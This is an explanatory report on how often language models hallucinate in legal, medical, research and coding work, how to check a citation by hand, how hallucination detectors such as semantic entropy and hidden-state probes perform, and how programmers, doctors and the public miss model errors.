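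These results date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. HalluHard partly updates them, because Fan and colleagues took most of its legal questions from the same set. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search hallucinated in 33.0 percent of its legal claims. This rate shows no apparent improvement, but it is not directly comparable with the earlier results because it is a share of claims rather than replies, it comes from a general chatbot, and the judge failed any citation with even one wrong detail.

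In 2026, Harvey, a legal AI company, tested models on whole briefs. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that later courts had set aside. They also needlessly conceded points and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A needless concession harms the client, but it isn't a hallucination, since every statement in it may be true.

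### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on it, with a few exceptions where the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. Fabricated cases are the best-known type, but Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn notes that he also records false quotations, misrepresented cases and cases that courts have since overturned.

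The number of recorded legal cases involving AI hallucinations was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Eleven months earlier, it was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks counts more than 800 with licensed lawyers.

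The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. At the end of December 2025 he had counted 712, so his count for that period has since grown by about a third. If the recent quarters grow by as much, the third quarter could end up above the first quarter's present figure, though that figure will presumably grow too. The fourth quarter's count is the least complete.

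The database also can't show how often legal filings contain hallucinations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI. A case enters the database only after a judge or an opponent notices the problem and a court writes about it. Opponents will notice at once if they can't find a cited case, but they may never read a real case closely enough to see that the filing misdescribes it. The database's total would therefore fall if invented cases became rarer, even if misdescribed ones stayed as common.

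### Invented medical facts and wrong diagnoses

Suppose a patient's notes record chest pain and a swollen leg. A model that reports a fever the notes don't mention has invented a fact. If it instead reads the notes correctly but diagnoses a strained muscle when the patient has a blood clot in the lung, it has made a reasoning error, which even perfect citations wouldn't prevent. The studies below measure whether medical statements match their sources, not how often models misdiagnose patients.

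In 2025, Wu and colleagues automated the checking of sources that models cite for medical answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that 50 to 90 percent of replies were not fully supported by the cited sources, depending on which of seven models was tested. About 30 percent of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

One possible remedy is to make the model quote its source word for word, so that software can confirm that the words appear there. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this on clinical claims. When a claim had at least one genuine quotation, the quotation fully supported it in 33.8 to 79.0 percent of cases, depending on the model. Quotations that gave no support were rare. A typical fault was an "unsupported addition", in which the quotation covers only part of the claim. For example, a model might quote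 a finding that a drug lowers blood pressure but write that it also prevents strokes. The addition is easy to miss because the quotation is exact and relevant.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave AI agents unsolved questions in biomedicine and checked the identifiers of the papers and trials they cited. Nearly all were real, except those from GLM-5.1, which invented trial registration numbers. Two judge models then compared each real source with the claim:

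| Agent's model | Real citations | Wrong source, by GLM-5.1 | Wrong source, by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

GLM-5.1 rated its own citations harshly, though slightly less harshly than Claude did. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected some papers that support the claim later in the text. Citations to the wrong paper were about as common in otherwise well-grounded answers as in other answers, so the references in a good answer still need checking.

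The rates in these studies look inconsistent mainly because the studies treat partial support differently. *OpenBioRQ* counts a citation as wrong only if the source gives no support. GLM-5.1 graded about another 47 percent of the citations as partially supported, and counting those as failures would raise the rate from 16 percent to more than 60 percent. HalluHard counts partial support as a failure, which is one reason its medical rates are so high.

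### What web search changes

Web search had very different effects on the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without it. The coding figures are shares of replies, while the other figures are shares of claims.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
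| with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search reduced hallucination most in research and medicine for both models. The questions there concern particular papers and guidelines, many of them obscure, and a search can supply the details the model lacks. In law, search helped Opus less and did not help GPT-5.2, whose hallucination rate rose by 2 points, within the margin of error. Opus's 3-point rise in coding is also within the margin of error. Much of the law in the test is textbook material that the models already handled fairly well without search, and the remaining questions often require deciding which authority applies. With search, law went from having by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three document-based subjects for Opus to having slightly the highest.

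On research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted reference and content failures separately. They instructed their judge to count a claim with a bad reference as a content failure too, because a source that can't be found can't support the claim. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the content failure rate therefore gives approximately the share of claims whose source exists but doesn't support them.

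| Model | Reference failure | Content failure | Real source, no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures in both models. It also halved the share of Opus's claims that misdescribe a real source, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. With search, the two models cited sources that exist about equally often, but GPT-5.2 was wrong about their content twice as often as Opus. A user who checked only whether the sources exist would miss this difference.

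Fan and colleagues offer two reasons. Models often couldn't open PDFs, the format of most research papers, so they may have cited papers after reading little more than the title and abstract. GPT-5.2 also retrieved more research papers, while Opus relied more on encyclopedia pages, which are easier to open and summarise. Opus's lower rate may therefore come partly from using easier sources.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a much larger test. The researchers asked ten models with web search 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities, covering medicine, law, programming and other subjects. A judge model then compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. In 30.6 percent of the citations, the answering model had distorted what the page said or claimed something that wasn't there. The researchers also rated whether each source suited the subject,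 so a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that misrepresent the source | 42.3% | 12.3% | 30.6% |
| Citations to an unsuitable source | 8.0% | 30.1% | 27.1% |

GPT-5 chose better sources but misreported them more often, while Claude Haiku did the opposite. No model was good at both. The rate of misrepresentation depended much more on the model than on the type of question. For most models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance as in other subjects. With search switched on, whether a citation reports its source accurately may therefore depend more on the product than on the subject, but medical and legal users have more reason to check whether the source is suitable.

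These figures cover only the pages that Seo and colleagues could download, about 58 percent of the web addresses. Forums blocked downloads most often, and the researchers think the true failure rates are higher as a result.

A citation can be unfaithful even when the model has retrieved the right page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that retrieves documents. They found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage had produced the statement. A model can write a sentence from memory and then cite a page on the same topic.

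Models seem to do better when they are given the exact paper and asked narrow questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes another study, in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles on weather modelling with 86 to 98 percent accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but it did not have to find the right articles itself.

### Checking one citation

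Suppose a model writes that "commercial legal research tools invent court cases in 17 to 33 percent of their answers" and cites Magesh and colleagues in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025. Checking this takes four steps.

1. Find the source. The journal's own website lists a paper with this title, so it exists. An entry in Google Scholar would be weaker evidence, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for papers that don't exist but that other papers cite.
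2. Match its details. The authors, journal and year agree with the publisher's page, which gives volume 22, pages 216 to 242. A version from 2024 also turns up, but it is a preprint of the same paper, so the different date isn't an error.
3. Open the passage. The abstract says that the tools hallucinate between 17 and 33 percent of the time. A hurried reader would stop here and approve the claim. The definition of a hallucination comes several pages later, and it covers any false statement and any citation that doesn't support the text.
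4. Compare it with the claim, one part at a time. "Commercial legal research tools" is right, though the study covered only three. "17 to 33 percent of their answers" is right. "Invent court cases" is wrong, because the count includes replies like the one about Judge Wilgarten, which cited a real case.

A correct version would be "In spring 2024, three commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of 202 test questions." The original gave a false account of the study even though its source was real, its details were accurate and its numbers were right. Splitting a claim into parts exposes errors like this, as well as the unsupported additions in the medical study.

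For American court cases, the free Citation Lookup on the website CourtListener handles the first step, but Hicks stresses that it can't be used to check whether a case supports the point. Legal work also needs a fifth step, which is to look the case up in a citator, a service that records whether later courts have overturned it. If the passage relies on an older case, as in the *Reynolds* example, that case needs the same check. The equivalent in medicine is to make sure a guideline is the current edition.

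A dead link in a model's answer doesn't prove that the model invented it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an older finding that half the web links in US Supreme Court opinions, which people wrote, no longer led to the original content. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, can show whether a page ever existed at a dead link's address.

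Chatbots did poorly at the first two steps when *GhostCite* tested 13 models with web search on 100 references, half of them real. On average they judged 38 percent correctly, which is worse than chance. The best model scored 56 percent. It rejected all 50 of the bad references, but also 44 of the 50 real ones.

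## Software that flags likely hallucinations

Checking a single citation by hand can take several minutes, so checking every sentence a model writes is impractical. A hallucination detector reduces the work by scoring each reply or statement, so that a person checks only those above a chosen threshold. Some detectors send the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary. Others analyze values the model computes internally or compare its text with documents.

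Most studies rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong reply higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing often changes its answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of the cancer drug sotorasib. Asked which protein the drug targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out:

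1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model compares them and puts two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread across them.

If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

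Suppose someone asks a model ten times which version of pandas removed `df.append`. It answers 2.0 seven times (in various wordings), 1.5 twice and 1.4 once. The fractions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230, or about 0.80. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.35.

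With a threshold of 0.5 on the undivided scale, the software would flag this question even though most of the answers are right. Because it gives the question a single score, a user who received "2.0" would get the same warning as one who received "1.4".

This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot. Its main drawback is the computation it requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Grouping is also harder for long technical answers, since two correct programs may share almost no lines and two correct proofs may use different methods.

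### Errors the model repeats every time

If all ten answers name the same wrong version, they form one group with p = 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Farquhar and colleagues say they designed the method for arbitrary errors, not for misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers to trivia and science questions, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and separated the errors that appeared every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and the repeated ones with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54.

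Both results are partly due to how Tan and colleagues sorted the errors, because the repeated group contains only questions with no disagreement. Scores below 0.5 are possible because correct answers sometimes vary. More worryingly, repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly in larger Qwen and Llama models, while varying errors became much less frequent. Asking again may therefore catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors, though the largest models in this test had only about 70 billion parameters.

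Asking a different company's model helps more. Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated the error on only 9.6 percent of the questions for which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement between two models is a reason to check the answer, though it doesn't show which model is wrong.

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, collected 150 answers to each of 200 prompts from ten small models. Correct answers were closer together in meaning than wrong ones. With 30 to 50 labelled answers, their software could classify the rest quite accurately. But they kept only prompts for which the model had also given several correct answers, so they didn't test cases where the model is wrong every time.

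For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and only a handful of cases were clear failures of consistency. In one, a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

The other weaknesses Full Fact found are harder to catch by repeating a question. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A chatbot could give Scottish users the English rule every day, and repetition would not reveal the error because the answers would be consistent. Answers that change between days aren't always guesses either, because the policy may have changed or the chatbot may have found a different web page.

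### Reading the model's internal numbers

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. Researchers usually train one as follows:

1. Have the model answer many questions with known answers, and label each reply right or wrong.
2. Record the hidden state at one layer of the model, often at the last token of the answer.
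3. Fit a weight for each number so that wrong answers get high scores. In the simplest probes, the score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, the h's are the recorded numbers and the w's are the weights.
4. Test the probe on questions it was not trained on.

A trained probe takes little compute to run because it needs only one answer. It can also catch some repeated errors. In Tan and colleagues' test, probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied.

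Users can't see a commercial chatbot's hidden states, but they can feed its reply to an open model and examine that model's hidden states instead. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also worked on text from others, and that probes on larger models worked better.

Probes perform much worse on subjects they weren't trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes on the activity of individual neurons in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions in each of six subjects and tested every probe on every subject. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a probe was trained on and 0.563 on the others. The table shows four of the six subjects.

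| Trained on | General knowledge | Law | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Classifiers transfer between law and science better than between most pairs of subjects, perhaps because both involve applying rules to cases. Code is the weakest subject, even for a classifier trained on code. The code questions are about whether an existing program has a security flaw, so a wrong answer is a misjudgement rather than an invented function. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would catch calls like `read_jsonl`.

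The tasks may also explain some odd results. One classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, far worse than guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one subject and correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that a classifier has partly learned to recognise the answer "yes". If a model's errors are mostly false yeses in one subject and false noes in another, such a classifier trained on the first will be reliably wrong on the second.

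Probes transfer better between similar tasks. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on science questions and tested it on trivia, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by an average of about 2 points out of 100 on varying errors and 6 on repeated ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a loss of under 5 percent when only the style of the prompt changed and the trivia questions came from the same set. Both tests used only short factual questions, so they don't show that a probe trained on trivia would work on legal advice or proofs.

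A high score on a mixed dataset can also be misleading. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a collection of replies that models wrote from supplied texts or data. One model hallucinated in 86 percent of its replies when it turned structured data into prose, but in only about half when it answered questions or wrote summaries. A rule that labeled every data-to-prose reply a hallucination had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, a leading detector.

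The same could happen with a detector that covers several subjects. Ren and colleagues reported rates of 60 percent for mathematics (including reasoning errors) and 17 percent for emails. At those rates, with equal numbers of replies from each topic, a detector that flagged all the mathematics and none of the emails would score 0.73 without using anything about a reply except its topic. A fair test has to report each subject separately.

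When Dubanowska and colleagues moved their detectors from RAGTruth to another set of questions, nearly all performed close to chance. A simple probe fell from 0.80 to 0.51, though the mixture of tasks in RAGTruth raised the first score.

### Comparing statements with documents

Some detectors work like HalluHard's judge, which searches for passages about each claim and uses a model to check whether the passages support it. When the user has supplied the documents, as when asking for a summary, the detector can skip the search.

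Of the three approaches, only this one can catch a confident, repeated error in a principled way, because its evidence comes from outside the model. It works best for short claims that one accessible passage can confirm or refute, such as the date of a ruling or the dose in a guideline.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) combines this approach with a probe. An open model reads the reply along with its source, and a classifier uses that model's hidden states to predict whether the source supports the reply. On RAGTruth, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 when the researchers pooled all the tasks and 0.859 when they scored each task separately and averaged the results. On question answering from another dataset, HaluEval, it scored between 0.837 and 0.943.

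That is far better transfer than the probes above achieved, possibly because comparing a reply with a source is a similar task in any subject. But HaluEval may be unusually easy. Ren and colleagues point out that its makers instructed ChatGPT to write plausible false answers, which can differ from the errors a model makes by accident.

Both datasets supply the source, so neither tests how well a detector works when it has to find the source itself. A search may find nothing because the model invented the claim or because the claim is true but obscure. Software that flags every unsupported claim will raise more false alarms in subjects with few sources, where it is most needed, but software that lets those claims through will miss fabrications.

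Sometimes nobody has yet published the evidence a checker needs. Full Fact identified some chatbot mistakes about news stories before it had published its own articles on them. A checker that relied on those articles would have found nothing at the time.

Technical sources cause a different problem, because even the right page may not show whether a claim is true. According to Python's manual, `json.loads` accepts additional named arguments, and a checker could easily take that as support for the invented `ignore_comments`. Similarly, a checker can use a textbook to confirm that the dominated convergence theorem exists, but not that its conditions hold in a particular proof. Good measurements of how often detectors fail in this way are hard to find, since most tests use news articles, encyclopedia entries and other ordinary prose.

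### Judging a reply without any evidence

The simplest detector is a language model that checks a reply for hallucinations. Ren and colleagues tested six open models this way on AuthenHallu, their set of 800 hand-graded replies from real conversations. Hallucinations appeared in 251 of the replies. The table gives results for four of the models. The last two columns are approximate counts calculated from the percentages.

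| Judge | Hallucinations caught | Flags that were right | Caught, of 251 | False alarms, of 549 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.1% | 53.9% | 181 | 155 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 64.5% | 63.3% | 162 | 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 56.9% | 115 | 87 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.9% | 62.0% | 70 | 43 |

Gemma caught the most hallucinations but still missed more than a quarter of them, and nearly half of its flags were false alarms. Ren and colleagues combine the two percentages into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. Qwen-3-32B scored highest, at 63.9. Flagging every reply would score 47.8, so Llama-3.3-70B, at 50.8, was barely useful, and Mistral, at 38.5, was worse than flagging everything.

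When the researchers compared pairs of trained human graders in the same way, the average F1 score was 73.8, so a perfect score of 100 isn't a realistic ceiling. The best model scored about ten points below the human average, and some of its apparent errors are probably matters of opinion.

Majority votes among three or five models didn't beat Qwen alone, which suggests the models tended to make the same mistakes. Also showing the judge the previous exchange raised Qwen's score only slightly, to 64.3, and lowered the scores of the other five. Newer and larger models, which the test didn't include, would probably do better. The results also combine all topics, from algebra to emails, so they don't show where a judge is most useful.

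### The same detector in several subjects

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison across subjects. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four models. SAPLMA and MIND are probes, and SelfCheckGPT compares one answer with several others.

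| Detector | Question answering | School mathematics | TheoremQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 64 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| Semantic entropy | 62 | 56 | 59 | 61 |
| SelfCheckGPT (version that tests for contradictions) | 67 | 72 | 53 | 58 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being false | 73 | 79 | 66 | 68 |
| SAPLMA | 78 | 78 | 74 | 67 |
| MIND | 77 | 79 | 80 | 61 |

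Programming is the hardest subject for both probes. MIND does about equally well on factual questions and mathematics but scores 16 or more points lower on code. None of the 16 detectors averaged above 68 on code. Asking a model how confident it is works poorly in every subject. The probability it gives to the word "False" when judging its own answer is much more informative, but reading that probability requires more access than some commercial services give.

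Semantic entropy does worse here than in Tan and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues used only five sampled answers, and their data include repeated errors as well as varying ones. Other detectors also look weaker than their developers reported. For example, *ICR Probe* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.66 on datasets its probe had not trained on. In OpenHalDet, the same probe averaged 0.58 to 0.61 on question answering, even though Li and colleagues set aside part of each dataset for training. Different underlying models may account for some of that gap.

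The low scores in programming may be partly due to how the detectors were tested. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every reply, including the programs, by comparing it with reference answers. Running the code would give more reliable labels, and wrong labels make a detector look worse than it is. One of the two programming sets, HumanEval, also has only 164 problems. None of the more than 500 scores by subject falls below 50, although a useless detector should score below 50 about half the time. The researchers may have reversed the direction of detectors that scored below 50, which would inflate the scores of the weakest ones.

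In the mathematics columns, reasoning errors count as hallucinations, and the problems have short final answers. TheoremQA tests whether a model can apply theorems, not prove them. None of the 17 datasets requires a proof, so OpenHalDet provides no evidence on whether repeated sampling or a probe could catch an invented lemma in research mathematics. The section on advanced mathematics describes the alternatives that have been measured on proofs, which are judge models and formal checks. For everyday programming, running the code is still a better first check than any score in the last column.

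### How often a flag is right

A detector that works equally well in every subject is less useful where errors are rarer, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms. Suppose it catches 80 percent of wrong statements and also flags 10 percent of correct ones. In a subject where 5 percent of statements are wrong, 1,000 statements include 50 errors, and the detector catches 40. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct statements, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30 percent, are right.

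| Statements that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 statements | Flags that are right | Unflagged statements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 240 | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 450 | 89% | 18% |

If a fraction t of all statements is wrong, and a detector flags a fraction s of the wrong statements and a fraction f of the correct ones, then the fraction of flagged statements that are wrong is st/(st + f(1 − t)).

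The last column shows the opposite trend. When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, but an unflagged statement is very likely to be correct. When half the statements are wrong, nearly every flag is justified, but almost one in five unflagged statements is also wrong. A programmer asking about a popular library may therefore start to ignore the warnings, while a researcher asking about obscure papers may trust unflagged statements too much.

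Few real detectors can catch 80 percent of errors while flagging only 10 percent of correct replies. That performance corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 if the detector's scores for correct and incorrect replies follow bell curves of the same width. On the same assumption, MIND, set to flag 10 percent of correct replies, would catch about 44 percent of errors in school mathematics and 19 percent in programming. If 5 percent of the programs were wrong, only about one in eleven flagged programs would contain an error.

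The threshold may also need to change. *Grounding Probes* reports that the probe still ranked replies well on new data, but its default threshold fitted less well. Anyone using a detector in a new subject should therefore label a sample from that subject first. With 200 correct statements in the sample, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

The right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the subject where 5 percent of statements are wrong, a detector that catches 80 percent of them can flag only about 1 percent of correct statements if 80 percent of its flags are to be right. A team that can't achieve that might accept the false alarms if each takes a few seconds to dismiss, as with a package name, but probably not if each means rereading a court ruling.

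## What people notice and what they miss

Most chatbot users have no software to detect hallucinations and rely on their own reading to catch errors. In experiments, programmers, doctors and members of the public all missed many errors, and subject expertise helped less than one might expect.

### Programmers and convincing answers

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of this kind, tested the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. It compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions with the accepted human answers and found incorrect information in 52 percent of them. Almost all the code was syntactically valid, so the errors were mostly in the logic, the concepts or the use of library functions. Current models do far better.

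The researchers then asked 12 programmers to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers could search the web and run code, and all of them tested code from at least one answer. They still failed to recognise wrong answers 39 percent of the time. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the margin of error is about 13 points. The programmers often missed errors when checking meant running the code in a proper programming environment or reading long documentation.

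Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but with such a small sample they could easily have failed to detect one.

A separate analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers shows that readers were responding to a style more formal and confident than people's. ChatGPT used phrases such as "this will certainly fix it" and warned less often about side effects. In the main sample, 77 percent of its answers were wordier than necessary. The programmers preferred the ChatGPT answer about 35 percent of the time, and 77 percent of those preferred answers were wrong.

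These programmers had a human answer beside each of ChatGPT's. Chatbot users normally don't have one to compare, so they might miss more errors. But a programmer who needs the code will eventually run it on a real task and may find the error then.

### Confidence without discernment

People can barely tell right answers from wrong ones just by reading them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans a model's answers with short explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

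When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on the multiple-choice questions. This was partly because the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. People asking a current model ordinary questions would probably overestimate its accuracy by less. The AUROC depends less on the share of wrong answers, so it is the more useful result today.

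In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations were around 100 words for two of the models and 64 for the third, while short ones were between 24 and 34 words. People trusted the long explanations more but were no better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". This difference is too small to show that length made people worse at spotting errors.

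Those phrases did affect readers. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, and when the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' ratings became more accurate. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. When participants rejected the model's choice, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

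People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging the model's answers. But these were members of the public rating themselves, so a physicist might still be better at judging answers about physics.

Readers who miss an error may not feel even a vague unease about it. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) examined the brain activity of 27 people as they read model-written text. Their responses to hallucinated and accurate words differed only when they correctly recognised the hallucination. Errors that fitted the context and read smoothly produced no distinct response.

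### Experts in their own field

Specialists know more but may not check the part that is wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions. Invented citation details were common, but the experts rarely caught them. One expert noticed an error only because the model had got that expert's own name wrong. When experts used a checklist of error types, some kinds of hallucination were among the errors they found most often. They evidently knew enough to find such errors once prompted to look.

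Researchers have run more formal experiments with doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

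| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in the reasoning score averaged 14 points over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. Most of these errors would be wrong diagnoses rather than invented facts, but the physicians had to catch them in the same way.

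Both groups used AI, so the gap between them combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit the other group got from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals that separates the two effects. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than diagnoses made without AI.

Experience gives some protection against being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

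| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated without a language model, so there was no fluent explanation to persuade anyone. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Patients are less able to catch errors. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot medical advice, lay users mostly agreed about the accurate advice, but they rejected the inaccurate advice in some scenarios and often accepted it in others.

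Evidence on mathematicians is less direct, and some of it comes from people who grade proofs for benchmarks. On BrokenArXiv, the human grader made a few mistakes even though every statement in that test is false. An expert who knows that a problem is open has a similar reason to doubt a claimed solution. The Decoder mentions a Stanford mathematics professor who put the same unsolved problem to OpenAI's models for a year and got wrong answers from the earlier versions. A routine lemma several pages into a proof usually doesn't arouse suspicion.

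The court decisions in Charlotin's database show that lawyers miss invented and misdescribed cases, but not how often. They also don't show whether a lawyer read the cited ruling and misjudged it or never opened it.

### Errors that users report

AI companies can also learn about errors from users who flag a reply as wrong. OpenAI removes personal details from such conversations and builds a test from them. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results on that test and two others, one of typical fact-heavy conversations and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was more than 60 percent lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30 percent lower on the other two.

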